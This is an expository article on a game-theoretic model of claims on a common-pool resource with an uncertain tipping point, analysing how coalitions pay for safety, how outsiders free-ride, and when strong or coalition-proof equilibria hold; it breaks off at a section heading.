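# Free-riding on a coalition that pays for safety: why outsiders keep risky claims

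## The game: claims on a resource whose safe limit is uncertain

A common-pool resource is a stock that several users draw on and cannot easily keep each other from using, such as a fishery, a groundwater basin or the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. Some of these resources tolerate heavy use up to a tipping point and then fail abruptly, and often nobody knows exactly where that point is. To be certain of avoiding it, users must keep their total use at or below the lowest level at which it might lie. A group of users can achieve this for everyone by cutting its own use far enough, and the others then enjoy the same safety while using as much as before. Economists have modeled this situation as a simple game, which helps explain when a group will cut its use enough to remove the risk and when the risk persists.

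Suppose that three agents share a resource that holds 24 units with probability p and 18 units otherwise. Each must claim an amount before anyone learns how much the resource holds. If the claims total no more than that amount, each agent receives its claim. If they total more, all three get nothing. If each agent claims 8, the total is 24, so each receives 8 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Now suppose that two of the agents agree to cut their claims to 5. The total falls to 5 + 5 + 8 = 18, which is available in either case. The two agents that cut their claims are now certain to receive 5 each. The third agent, which gave up nothing, is now certain to receive 8.

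### The general game

Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2019) used the numbers 18 and 24 and groups of three in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons*, and also worked out the theory. They started from the Nash demand game, in which each player demands a share of a known sum and everyone gets nothing if the demands total more than the sum. They made the sum uncertain and named the result the stochastic Nash demand game.

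There are n agents, who choose their claims simultaneously. Agent i's claim is x_i, the total of all claims is X, and the total of everyone's claims except i's is X_−i. The resource can sustain a total of l, the safe level, for certain. With probability p it can sustain the larger total h, the high level. All agents know l, h and p. Agent i's expected payoff is

- u_i(x_i) if X ≤ l,
- p · u_i(x_i) if l < X ≤ h,
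- 0 if X > h,

where u_i is the agent's utility from receiving its claim, with u_i(0) = 0.

Once the total passes the safe level l, the chance of collapse jumps to 1 − p and stays there up to h. In the three-agent example, a total of 19 is as dangerous as a total of 24. A group that has passed l therefore has no reason to stop before h.

If the resource collapses, agents get nothing, not even the value of what they took before the collapse. Bochet and colleagues justify this by assuming that agents live long enough to make the gains from a brief period of overuse negligible compared with those from a lifetime of sustained use. Agents must also make their claims before they learn the true limit.

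The utility function is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. This is the standard way to represent attitudes to risk. An agent whose utility function is a straight line is risk-neutral and values a certain 6 and an even chance of 12 or nothing equally. If the line bends downwards, the agent is risk-averse and prefers the certain 6. The model allows both but excludes agents who enjoy gambling, so its results don't depend on agents being reckless.

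### What one agent does, given the others

An agent that knows the others' total claim X_−i has at most two sensible options. It can claim l − X_−i, which brings the total to the safe level l, or it can accept the risk and claim h − X_−i, which brings the total to the high level h. It compares u_i(l − X_−i) with p · u_i(h − X_−i) and chooses the claim with the larger value. If the others already claim more than l, the agent can't keep the total at the safe level, so it claims whatever is left below h. If the others claim more than h, its own claim makes no difference.

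In the three-agent example with risk-neutral agents and p = 0.4, if the other two claim 12 between them, an agent can take a certain 6 or a 40 percent chance of 12, worth 4.8 on average. It takes the 6. If the others claim 16, it can take a certain 2 or a 40 percent chance of 8, worth 3.2 on average, so it gambles. The cut-off is 14, where a certain 4 equals the average value of a 40 percent chance of 10. Bochet and colleagues prove that every agent has exactly one such cut-off. As the others claim more, the safe remainder shrinks to nothing, while the risky remainder never falls below h − l as long as the others stay within the safe level. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for an agent that expects restraint from the others.

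A Nash equilibrium is a set of claims from which no agent can gain by changing its own claim alone. In symbols, v_i(x_i, X_−i) ≥ v_i(x′_i, X_−i) for every agent i and every alternative claim x′_i, where v_i is the expected payoff above. The game has three kinds:

- In a safe equilibrium, claims add up to l and every agent receives its claim for certain. The authors' word is "cautious". With p = 0.4 and risk-neutral agents, the claims (6, 6, 6) qualify, and so do (5, 5, 8).
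- In a risky equilibrium, claims add up to h and everything is lost with probability 1 − p. The authors' word is "dangerous". The claims (8, 8, 8) qualify.
- In a dreadful equilibrium, which keeps the authors' name here, claims are so high that no single agent can prevent collapse, because the others' claims exceed h whichever agent one looks at. If all three agents claim 13, each faces a total of 26 from the other two. All get nothing, and none can do anything about it alone.

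No equilibrium has a total below l or strictly between l and h, because any agent could then claim a little more without changing the probability that the total exceeds the safe limit.

In a safe equilibrium, the others' claims, l − x_i, must not exceed agent i's cut-off, for every agent i. Adding up this condition over all n agents shows that a safe equilibrium exists exactly when the cut-offs sum to at least (n − 1)l. By the same reasoning, a risky equilibrium exists exactly when they sum to at most (n − 1)h. The second bound is larger, so at least one kind of equilibrium always exists, and both exist when the sum falls between the bounds. In the example, the three cut-offs of 14 sum to 42, which lies between 36 and 48, so both kinds exist.

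Risk aversion shifts these ranges, but they still overlap. For three risk-neutral agents and levels of 18 and 24, risky equilibria exist when p is at least 0.25 and safe ones when p is at most 0.5. If utility is the square root of the amount received, a moderate degree of risk aversion, these thresholds rise to 0.5 and about 0.71. At p = 0.6, three such agents could settle at (6, 6, 6), for a utility of 2.45 each, or at (8, 8, 8), for an expected utility of 1.70 each. All three would be better off at the first outcome, but an agent at the second that switched alone to a safe claim could claim only 2, which would lower its utility to 1.41.

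Bochet and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, notably a 2009 model by Yann Bramoullé and Nicolas Treich in which risk-averse users of a commons respond to uncertainty by holding back. They attribute the difference to the probability distribution of the safe limit, which has one peak in the earlier models and two in theirs, as might happen when experts fall into two camps over where a tipping point lies. Using just two possible limits is a simplification. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Collective Risk-Taking with Threshold Effects* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2015), instead uses a smooth distribution with a large hump around 8 and a small one around 18. Three agents with square-root utility still have two symmetric equilibria, one in which each claims 2.29 and one in which each claims 5.42.

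Very strong risk aversion removes the risky equilibria in a group of three, but it may not in a larger group. *Collective Dangerous Behavior* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2013), the first working paper with this team of four, contains a corollary that risky equilibria always exist when n is greater than h/(h − l), whatever p is and however much the agents fear risk. With levels of 18 and 24, the ratio is 4, so the result applies to groups of five or more. Suppose five agents claim 4.8 each, for a total of 24. If one of them gave up its entire claim, the total would still be 19.2, above the safe level of 18, so only a joint cut can make the group safe. In the group of three, one agent could do this alone by cutting its claim from 8 to 2, though it would lose most of its claim.

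### What a coalition does, given the outsiders

Nash equilibrium doesn't account for joint cuts, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026, *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*). Strong Nash equilibrium also requires that no group can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members. The idea goes back to a 1959 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann, *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*. That paper used "strong equilibrium points" to study a game that the same players repeat many times, according to the summary in its sequel, *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960). Bochet and colleagues apply the idea to a single round of claims.

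Call a group of agents who change their claims together a coalition, T, and everyone else the outsiders. A set of claims x is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition T has alternative claims x′_T such that

v_i(x′_T, x_−T) ≥ v_i(x_T, x_−T) for every member i of T,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. A coalition can be a single agent, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. It can also be the whole group. A move counts even if only one member gains, provided that no other member loses.

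The outsiders' claims, x_−T, are the same on both sides of the inequality, so the coalition compares its position before and after the move on the assumption that nobody else reacts. In the three-agent example, the two cutters compare a certain 5 with a gamble on 8, assuming that the third agent will go on claiming 8. That agent might prefer to claim 14, which would push the total back up to 24. If it is risk-neutral and p = 0.4, it will stay at 8, because a 40 percent chance of 14 is worth 5.6, less than the certain 8 it already has. At p = 0.6 the gamble is worth 8.4, so it would claim 14. The strong test does not distinguish between these cases. It also ignores whether the two cutters would keep their word to each other, which a different concept, coalition-proof equilibrium, takes into account.

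Bochet and colleagues prove that every safe equilibrium passes the strong test and that every dreadful one fails it. Dreadful equilibria fail because a group in which everyone gets nothing can move together to any outcome that gives them something. Passing is unusual, since strong Nash equilibria generally fail to exist, as Liu and colleagues note, and the claims game also has none for some values of p. Suppose again that the three agents are risk-neutral and that p = 0.6. Each cut-off is then 9, so the cut-offs sum to 27, but a safe equilibrium would need them to sum to 36. Only risky and dreadful equilibria remain. From any risky equilibrium, the whole group could cut every claim by a quarter, reducing the total from 24 to 18. Each agent with a positive claim would gain, because it would get three quarters of that claim for certain instead of a 60 percent chance of all of it. So in every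 outcome, either a single agent or the whole group can gain by changing its claims. For example, the three agents would gain by moving together from (8, 8, 8) to (6, 6, 6), but each would then gain by raising its own claim to 12.

### Free-riding

The third agent in the opening example is a free rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines the problem as one in which each member of a group has an incentive not to contribute to a good that the group could efficiently produce together. The contribution can be resources, as when people pay for a police force, or restraint, as when they limit pollution. Here it is restraint, and the good is safety. The entry distinguishes cases where the good is not produced at all from cases where some people produce it and others enjoy it without contributing. The first happens at (8, 8, 8), where nobody produces any safety,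 and the second at (5, 5, 8), where the third agent benefits from the restraint of the other two. David Hume described the incentive in his *Treatise* of 1739–40, using the example of draining a meadow. Two neighbours can easily agree to do the work, he thought, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

In the claims game, an agent's best choice can depend on what the others claim. An agent that expects the other two to claim 6 each may well prefer to claim 6 itself, because a larger claim would put everything at risk. Many other free-rider problems have the structure of a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which holding back one's contribution is the best choice whatever the others do. In the claims game, the temptation is to let others make the cuts that get the group down to the safe level. Once they have, an outsider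 can have good reason not to push the total back above it.

### Where the model comes from

The game is older than the 2019 article. Laurent-Lucchetti, Leroux and Sinclair-Desgagné described the same three kinds of equilibrium in early 2011, in *Splitting an Uncertain (Natural) Capital*, with climate negotiations and other shared natural resources in mind. They also wrote that letting agents communicate and move together would eliminate the dreadful equilibria, leave the safe ones in place and "reduce the occurrence of dangerous equilibria".

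The three economists returned to the subject in "Haggling on the Verge of Disaster", a chapter in *Analyzing Global Environmental Issues*, edited by Dinar and Rapoport (2013). In their introduction, the editors report the chapter's main finding in nearly the same terms, that coalitions would eliminate all of the dreadful equilibria and some of the risky ones. Olivier Bochet then joined the three, and the work turned towards laboratory experiments. In the 2015 version, the result about coalitions is in an appendix, where group moves make "certain dangerous equilibria untenable". The appendix also allows for more than two possible limits, and the four suggest that a group might then step down from a very risky total to a less risky one and eventually to the safe one. By 2019 they were describing the status of risky equilibria as "not so clear-cut" and proving only that some of them are worse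 for everyone than a safe equilibrium within reach.

From 2011 onwards, the claim was only that letting agents move together reduces the number of risky equilibria, not that it eliminates them. It is not obvious why any should remain. Removing the risk benefits every agent that has a claim to lose, and the strong test lets a coalition include the whole group and assume that any outsiders will not change their claims.

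## Theory: when a coalition gains by paying for safety alone

A risky equilibrium can survive the strong test because some agents must give up h − l units between them to bring the total from h down to l, and no agent will give up more than removing the risk is worth to it. If all the agents together would not give up that much, they stay at the risky total, even if they can talk and move together freely. If two or three of them would, they can remove the risk for everyone. Bochet and colleagues do not state the condition that separates these cases, but it follows from their payoff function in a few steps.

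### The largest cut an agent would accept

Start at a risky equilibrium, where claims add up to h and agent i's expected payoff is p · u_i(x_i). A coalition T considers new claims, and the outsiders keep theirs. The new total can fall in three ranges:

- Above h, the resource collapses for certain and every member gets nothing.
- Above l but not above h, the probability of collapse stays at 1 − p, so a member gains only by claiming more. The total is already at h, so one member can claim more only if another claims less.
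- At or below l, every member receives its new claim for certain.

So only a move to l or below can benefit some members without hurting others. Going below l would waste part of the resource, so the coalition stops at l, and its members' cuts total exactly h − l.

To find out how much agent i would give up, let y_i be the certain amount that it values exactly as much as its present gamble:

u_i(y_i) = p · u_i(x_i).

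The difference between its present claim and this amount is its acceptable cut,

c_i = x_i − y_i.

An agent that cuts its claim by less than c_i gains from the move, and one that cuts by more loses. A risk-neutral agent that claims 8 when p = 0.5 values its gamble at 4, so its acceptable cut is 4. (This assumes that utility always rises with the amount received, which makes y_i unique.)

A coalition gains exactly when its members' acceptable cuts add up to more than the price of safety:

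Σ c_i > h − l, summed over the members of T.

If the sum is larger than h − l, the members can divide the cut so that each gives up less than its maximum. If it is smaller, every division makes at least one member worse off. If the two are equal, the only division that makes no member worse off leaves them all as well off as before, which does not count as a gain.

Suppose two risk-neutral agents claim 8 each, with p = 0.5 and levels of 18 and 24. Together they would accept cuts of up to 8, and safety requires cuts of 6. If each cuts by 3, each ends up with 5. Both would also gain if one cut by 3.5 and the other by 2.5. The condition determines whether the members can gain by making the cuts, but not how they divide them.

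### From a single agent to the whole group

For a coalition of one, the condition becomes the test for a Nash equilibrium. Claims that add up to h are a risky equilibrium when no single c_i exceeds h − l. This agrees with the cut-offs that Bochet and colleagues use. For a risk-neutral agent with p = 0.4, the cut-off is where the others claim 14 of the 24 units. The agent's own claim is then 10, and its acceptable cut is 10 − 4 = 6, which equals the price of safety.

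The coalition of all n agents can pay the most, because each agent with a positive claim adds a positive acceptable cut as long as p is below 1. A risky equilibrium is therefore strong exactly when the acceptable cuts of all n agents add up to no more than h − l, and there is no need to check smaller coalitions.

This also means that a risky equilibrium passes the strong test exactly when it is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other outcome would make at least one agent better off without making any other worse off.

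Free-riding matters when no single agent can pay for safety but a coalition can. A coalition is profitable when its members' acceptable cuts add up to more than h − l, so the smallest one can be found by adding agents, largest acceptable cut first, until the total exceeds h − l. If this coalition has fewer than n agents, the rest can benefit from safety without paying. If it has all n, the group can still reach safety, but only if everyone pays something.

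### Three risk-neutral agents

When the levels are 18 and 24 and each of the three agents claims 8, a risk-neutral agent will accept a cut of up to 8(1 − p), and safety requires a total cut of 6. One agent would make the whole cut alone if p is below 0.25, since 8(1 − p) then exceeds 6. When p is 0.25 or higher, no agent will do so, and (8, 8, 8) is an equilibrium. Two agents gain by cutting their claims to 5 each if 16(1 − p) exceeds 6, which requires p below 0.625. All three gain by cutting their claims to 6 each if 24(1 − p) exceeds 6, which requires p below 0.75. When p is 0.75 or higher, no coalition gains.

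If two agents cut their claims, each of them receives 5 and the outsider receives 8. If all three cut, each receives 6. The table compares these guaranteed amounts with the expected payoff from staying at 8.

| p | Expected payoff at (8, 8, 8) | Change for each of two members that cut to 5 | Change for the outsider that stays at 8 | Change for each agent if all cut to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | +2.6 | +5.6 | +3.6 |
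| 0.5 | 4.0 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | −0.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

The outsider gains in every row, even at p = 0.9, where no coalition would pay for safety. Every agent would welcome safety there, but it costs 6 units and the three together value it at only 2.4.

At p = 0.7, a coalition of two loses by paying for safety alone because the outsider gains more than the group as a whole. Moving from 24 to 18 raises the group's total expected payoff from 16.8 to 18, a gain of 1.2. The outsider's payoff rises by 2.4, so the two members lose 1.2 between them. If the third agent also cuts its claim, all three can share the gain of 1.2. At p = 0.5, the group gains 6 and the outsider takes 4, leaving 1 for each member.

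### The coalition's share of all claims

Acceptable cuts take a simple form when every agent has the utility function u(x) = x^α, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the agents are risk-neutral, and smaller values of α mean more risk aversion. The equation for y_i then gives y_i = p^(1/α) · x_i, so every agent would give up the same fraction of its claim, 1 − p^(1/α), to remove the risk. A coalition can pay for safety if this fraction of its combined claims is more than h − l. Dividing by h, the total of all claims, shows that the coalition must hold a share of all claims greater than

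(h − l) / (h(1 − p^(1/α))).

This expression does not depend on the number of agents. With levels of 18 and 24 and risk-neutral agents, the share is 0.25/(1 − p), which is about 36 percent at p = 0.3, 50 percent at p = 0.5 and 83 percent at p = 0.7. At p = 0.9 it would be 250 percent, so no coalition is large enough.

If all claims are equal, the share of claims is also the share of agents, and the smallest profitable coalition grows in proportion to the group, apart from rounding:

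| Agents in the group | Smallest profitable coalition, p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 36 | 51 | 84 |

Rounding matters most in small groups. At p = 0.7, every member of a group of three must take part, but a group of ten can have one free rider and a group of a hundred can have sixteen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes free-rider problems in which a subgroup, perhaps far smaller than the whole group, may benefit from providing a good for everyone even if only its own members contribute. In the claims game, such a subgroup can't hold just a small share of the claims. A coalition can't cut more than it holds, so one that holds h − l or less can never gain by acting alone, however low p is and however much its members fear the risk. With levels of 18 and 24, a coalition must hold more than a quarter of all claims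 to gain.

The coalition can still be small if a few agents claim most of the resource. Suppose two risk-neutral agents claim 10 each, forty others claim 0.1 each and p = 0.4. The two large claimants would each accept a cut of up to 6, or 12 together, and safety requires a total cut of only 6. They can make the whole cut themselves while the forty others keep their full claims. The forty could not do the same for the two, because their claims add up to only 4.

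Unequal claims also affect which agents a coalition needs. With claims of (10, 7, 7), risk-neutral agents and p = 0.6, a coalition must hold more than 15 units to gain by paying for safety alone. The large claimant and either of the others hold 17 units together, which is enough. The two smaller claimants hold only 14, so any coalition that gains must include the large claimant.

### Risk aversion

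A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff, so it accepts a larger cut to avoid the gamble than a risk-neutral agent would. Suppose the three agents at (8, 8, 8) with p = 0.7 have square-root utility, so that α = 0.5. Each then values its gamble at 0.7², or 0.49, of its claim instead of 0.7. That is worth a certain 3.92, so each would accept a cut of up to 4.08. Two agents would together accept cuts of up to 8.16, which is more than the price of 6, so two are enough, whereas risk-neutral agents needed all three. A member that cuts its claim to 5 raises its utility from 1.98 to 2.24, while the outsider's utility rises from 1.98 to 2.83.

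In these calculations, the agents' choices depend on p and α only through p^(1/α). Three agents with square-root utility and p = 0.7 therefore make the same choices as three risk-neutral agents with p = 0.49. For agents with square-root utility, the risk-neutral boundaries of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.75 become their square roots: 0.5, about 0.79 and about 0.87.

A coalition can profit at any p below 1 if its members are risk-averse enough, though the risk aversion required can be high. At p = 0.9, even the whole group of three doesn't profit by paying under square-root utility. With α = 0.25, all three can profit by paying together, and with α = 0.1, a coalition of two can.

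When agents differ in their attitudes to risk, the division of claims affects whether the group can leave the risky total. Suppose p = 0.8, two agents have square-root utility, and the third is risk-neutral. The two risk-averse agents would each give up 36 percent of their claims to remove the risk, and the risk-neutral agent would give up 20 percent. At (8, 8, 8), the acceptable cuts add up to 7.36, so the whole group can pay. If the risk-averse agents claim only 2 each and the risk-neutral agent claims 20, the sum falls to 5.44 and no coalition can pay. The risky equilibrium is strong whenever the risk-neutral agent holds at least 16.5 of the 24 units, because most of the claims then belong to the agent willing to give up the smallest share.

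In the 2015 version, Bochet and colleagues wrote that welfare in any Pareto-efficient risky equilibrium is "severely lopsided". That fits this mixed group but is not true in general. For example, at p = 0.9, three risk-neutral agents that claim 8 each are in a Pareto-efficient risky equilibrium with an equal division.

### The three propositions

The 2019 article has three propositions about equilibria. Proposition 1 covers moves by single agents and gives the two conditions on the sum of the cut-offs that determine which equilibria exist. A higher p lowers the cut-offs, which enlarges the set of risky equilibria and shrinks the set of safe ones. Greater risk aversion does the opposite.

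Safe equilibria are strong and dreadful ones are not (Proposition 2). The proof for safe equilibria shows why joint moves towards risk fail. Suppose that a coalition leaves a safe equilibrium and no member loses by it. Each member must then claim at least as much as before and some must claim more, which takes the total above l. A member whose partners have raised their claims has fewer of the h units left to claim than before the move. It preferred not to gamble alone when more units were left, so it loses by gambling now, contrary to the assumption.

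At (6, 6, 6) with risk-neutral agents and p = 0.4, an agent prefers its certain 6 to gambling alone on 12, which is worth only 4.8. If two agents gamble together, they split the extra 6 units, so each claims 9, which is worth only 3.6. The outsider still claims 6, but the value of its claim drops from 6 to 2.4.

A move towards safety has the opposite effects. Each member's cut helps the outsiders, and it also helps the other members by reducing how much they must give up. An agent that would lose by making the whole cut alone may gain by making half of it while another member makes the rest. So if no single agent can gain by moving alone, no group can gain by moving together towards risk, but a group may still gain by moving together towards safety.

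Proposition 3 identifies some risky equilibria from which they do. If a set of agents can get from a risky equilibrium to a safe one purely by cutting their claims, the safe equilibrium is better for everyone. The proof compares three amounts for each agent that cuts. Take the move from (8, 8, 8) to (5, 5, 8) at p = 0.4:

1. Since (5, 5, 8) is an equilibrium, a member prefers its certain 5 to raising its claim alone by the full 6 units. That would give it a 40 percent chance of 11, worth 4.4.
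2. The 11 units are more than the 8 that it claimed originally, because they include the 3 that its partner gave up.
3. A 40 percent chance of 11 is worth more than a 40 percent chance of 8, so the certain 5 must be worth more too.

When a coalition pays for safety, outsiders always gain, because they keep their claims and no longer face the risk. As a result, when all agents are alike and both safe and risky equilibria exist, everyone is better off with the equal safe division than with the equal risky one.

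The proposition applies only if the destination is an equilibrium. With risk-neutral agents, (5, 5, 8) is an equilibrium only up to p = 5/11, or about 0.45, because above that a member would rather gamble on 11. The acceptable-cut condition shows that two agents still gain by moving to (5, 5, 8) at any p below 0.625, if the move lasts.

The cut-offs imply a stronger result than Proposition 3, that every agent does at least as well in any safe equilibrium as in any risky one. In a safe equilibrium, the others claim no more than agent i's cut-off, so agent i is certain to receive at least l minus its cut-off. In a risky equilibrium, the others claim no less than the cut-off, so agent i receives at most h minus its cut-off, with probability p. The cut-off is defined as the point where the agent values these two limiting outcomes equally. With risk-neutral agents and p = 0.4, for example, every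 agent receives at least 4 in any safe equilibrium and has at most a 40 percent chance of 10 in any risky one.

So no agent does worse in any safe equilibrium than in any risky one. At least one does better, because the agents could all be indifferent only if their cut-offs summed to both (n − 1)l and (n − 1)h. It follows that as long as a safe equilibrium exists, the whole group can gain by leaving any risky equilibrium. A risky equilibrium can be strong only where no safe equilibrium exists. For three risk-neutral agents, the full picture is:

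| p | Equilibria, apart from dreadful ones | Fewest agents that gain by leaving (8, 8, 8) for safety | Strong equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Safe | One | Safe |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Safe and risky | Two | Safe |
| Above 0.5, below 0.625 | Risky | Two | None |
| 0.625 to just below 0.75 | Risky | Three | None |
| 0.75 and above | Risky | No coalition gains | Risky |

According to a footnote in the 2019 article, risky equilibria are always Pareto-efficient when they are the only equilibria, such as when p is very high. In this example, this is true only when p is at least 0.75. When p is between 0.5 and 0.75, all three agents would still be better off at (6, 6, 6) than at (8, 8, 8).

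### Larger groups

Bochet and colleagues showed in 2013 that a risky equilibrium always exists when n is greater than h/(h − l). They derive this from the fact that no cut-off can exceed l, so the n cut-offs sum to at most n · l, which is less than (n − 1)h when n exceeds that ratio.

Acceptable cuts lead to the same result more directly. If n agents divide h equally, each claims h/n. When n is at least h/(h − l), that claim is no larger than h − l, the total cut needed for safety, so no agent can make that cut alone and keep anything. With l = 18 and h = 24, this first happens with four agents, who claim 6 each.

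With fewer agents, a low enough p can eliminate the risky equilibria. In an example from the 2013 paper, three agents face levels of 9 and 12, which also have a ratio of 4. No risky equilibrium exists when p is below 0.25 for any utility function of the form x^α.

Coalitions do not lose their power as n grows, because the share of claims they need does not depend on n. Suppose that a hundred risk-neutral agents claim 0.24 each and that p = 0.1. Collapse is then nine times as likely as survival, but no agent can do anything about it alone. Any 28 of them together could remove the risk and gain by doing so, while the other 72 would keep claiming as much as before.

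Safe equilibria become rarer as the group grows. For n agents with utility x^α, they exist only if p^(1/α) is at most l/(l + n(h − l)). If the agents are risk-neutral, with l = 18 and h = 24, the highest p is 0.5 for three agents, about 0.23 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred. The limit falls because each agent's safe share shrinks as the group grows, while the extra amount it could win by gambling alone stays at 6. In a group of ten that divides 18 equally, for example, each agent receives 1.8 but could gamble alone for 7.8. Whatever its size, the group as a whole gains from a move to safety only when p is below 0.75. For ten risk-neutral agents, therefore, no outcome passes the strong test when p is between about 0.23 and 0.75.

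### Other limits and levels

When the safe level l is higher, agents have to give up less to reach it. The 2013 paper shows that raising l while h stays the same shrinks the set of risky equilibria. If l rises from 18 to 20 in the three-agent example, the total cut needed falls from 6 to 4. A single risk-neutral agent would then make the whole cut alone when p is below 0.5, so (8, 8, 8) is no longer an equilibrium for those values of p. Two agents gain by reducing their claims to 6 each when p is below 0.75, and all three can gain by cutting together when p is below about 0.83.

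With more than two possible limits, as in the 2015 appendix, a coalition can reduce the risk without removing it. The acceptable-cut condition stays the same, except that it replaces p with the probability that the resource survives at the present total divided by the probability that it survives at the new total.

Suppose that three risk-neutral agents claim 8 each and that the resource holds 24 units with probability 0.64, 21 with probability 0.31 and 18 with probability 0.05. Two agents would not gain by lowering total claims to 18 on their own, because that requires cuts of 6 and they would accept at most 5.76 between them. Lowering the total to 21 requires cuts of only 3, and they would accept up to about 5.2 because it raises the chance of survival from 64 to 95 percent. If they cut their claims to 6.5 each, their individual expected payoffs rise from 5.12 to about 6.18, and the outsider's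 rises to 7.6.

Gradualism, the stepwise descent that Bochet and colleagues suggested, stops here after one step, because a partial cut can leave too little risk to justify the rest. At a total of 21, only a 5 percent risk remains. All three agents together would give up only 1.05 units to remove it, but the last step requires giving up 3.

The condition also works for the smooth distribution in that appendix. At the riskier equilibrium, three agents with square-root utility claim 5.42 each, and the resource has about a 10 percent chance of surviving. At the more cautious one, they claim 2.29 each, and the chance is about 88 percent. Two agents could bring the total down to the cautious level by cutting their claims from 5.42 to about 0.73 each. Their expected utility would rise from about 0.22 to 0.75 each, while the outsider, still claiming 5.42, would see its own rise to about 2.06. The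 coalition gains despite making all the cuts because collapse is so likely at the riskier equilibrium.

### What the strong test hides

Moreno and Wooders (1996) call the strong test too demanding, since an outcome can fail it because of a joint move that would not itself last. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) requires agreements to be self-enforcing when players can talk but cannot make binding commitments.

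The strong test also does not reveal free-riding. If a smaller coalition can gain by paying for safety, the whole group can too, because each agent then pays less. A risky equilibrium therefore fails the test whenever all n agents could gain by moving together, a move that leaves nobody outside to free-ride. The risky equilibrium (8, 8, 8) fails at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.7, but an agent that refuses to pay fares differently in the two cases. At p = 0.7 the other two would not gain by paying for safety alone, so all three keep running the risk. At p = 0.5 the other two still gain by paying, and the agent that refused receives 8 for certain instead of the 6 it would get by contributing.

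## Theory: whether the safe outcome holds once the coalition has moved

When two of the three agents cut their claims from 8 to 5, they gain at any p below 0.625, provided that all three then keep their claims unchanged. But each of the three may have a reason to raise its claim. A coalition member could abandon its cut and claim all the room that the two cuts created, or the outsider could claim it. Either move would bring the total back to 24 and leave an agent that had kept to its cut worse off than if it had never made one.

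The examples below again use levels of 18 and 24 and risk-neutral agents that start at (8, 8, 8), unless they state otherwise.

### Members who go back on the cut

The claims (5, 5, 8) are an equilibrium only up to p = 5/11, or about 0.45. Above that, a coalition member would rather claim 11. If one member does so at p = 0.5, its partner's claim of 5 is worth 2.5, less than the 4 that each agent expected before anyone cut their claim. An agent that foresees this has good reason not to cut its claim.

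Between 5/11 and 0.625, the two agents therefore gain from a joint cut but cannot trust each other to stick to it. Every safe outcome has a similar limit.

An agent that claims x_i in a safe outcome could raise its claim by h − l and gamble on the larger amount, so it stays put only if x_i ≥ p(x_i + h − l), or

x_i ≥ p(h − l) / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the smallest claim that a risk-neutral agent will keep to. It is 4 units at p = 0.4, 6 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.6 and 18, the whole safe amount, at p = 0.75. If two agents cut their claims while the third stays at 8, the two have 10 units to share. Each needs at least the minimum, so a split of 5 each holds up to a higher p than any other division. If all three cut to 6, the safe outcome holds up to p = 0.5.

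When p is between 5/11 and 0.5, a safe outcome can hold only if the third agent gives up some of its 8 units. At p = 0.48, for instance, every agent needs at least 5.54 units, so the third can keep at most 6.92. Because the other two agents distrust each other, a cut by them alone would not last, so the third must either cut too or keep running the risk.

When p is above 0.5, no division of the 18 units is an equilibrium, even though all three agents prefer (6, 6, 6) to (8, 8, 8) until p reaches 0.75.

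In larger groups, the gap between a profitable cut and a lasting one is wider. If ten agents claim 2.4 units each and p is below 0.375, four of them gain by cutting their claims to 0.9 each to remove the risk, but they will keep to those claims only if p is at most 0.13. If a hundred agents claim 0.24 each and p is 0.1, any 28 can profitably remove the risk by cutting their claims to about 0.026 each. But each of the 28 could then gamble alone on about 6.03, which is worth 0.6. The other 72 would be tempted too, because a 10 percent chance of 6.24 is worth more than a certain 0.24.

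Risk aversion makes cuts last longer. With square-root utility, the boundary for the pair rises from 5/11 to about 0.67.

### Coalition-proof equilibrium

In defining coalition-proof equilibrium, Bernheim and colleagues argued that an agreement from which no single player gains by deviating may still fail, because a group may arrange a plausible deviation together. The group's deviation has to meet the same standard as the agreement that it breaks, so the definition builds up from the smallest coalitions:

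1. For a single agent, a claim is coalition-proof if it is a best reply to the claims of everyone else.
2. For a larger coalition, with the outsiders' claims fixed, a set of claims is self-enforcing if the claims of every smaller group within the coalition are coalition-proof, given what everyone else claims.
3. A self-enforcing set of claims is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing set would make every member of the coalition better off.

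A coalition-proof equilibrium is a set of claims that meets the third condition when the coalition is the whole group.

At (8, 8, 8), with p between 0.5 and 0.75, no agent gains by moving alone. Two agents can gain by moving together only if they bring the total down to 18. That leaves them 10 units to share, but each would need more than 6 to keep to its claim. All three moving together would have 18 units to share, and again each would need more than 6. Every joint move that benefits its members therefore gives at least one of them a reason to break it, so (8, 8, 8) is coalition-proof, even though it fails the strong test throughout this range.

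At p = 0.5 or below, (8, 8, 8) fails both tests. The whole group can move to (6, 6, 6), which is a safe equilibrium at these values of p, so no smaller group gains by leaving it. At p = 0.75 or above, (8, 8, 8) passes both tests.

Some unequal risky equilibria fail even when p is above 0.5. One example is (10.5, 10.5, 3) with p = 0.55. The two large claimants can cut to 7.5 each, bringing the total to 18. Both then do better than the 5.8 they expected before. Each also prefers its certain 7.5 to a 55 percent chance of 13.5, which is worth about 7.4, so the move is self-enforcing within the pair. But the third agent, which now has a certain 3, would rather take a 55 percent chance of 9. If it did, the pair's claims would be worth only about 4.1 each. The move counts against the original equilibrium only because the definition holds the outsider's claim fixed.

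### Which joint moves should count

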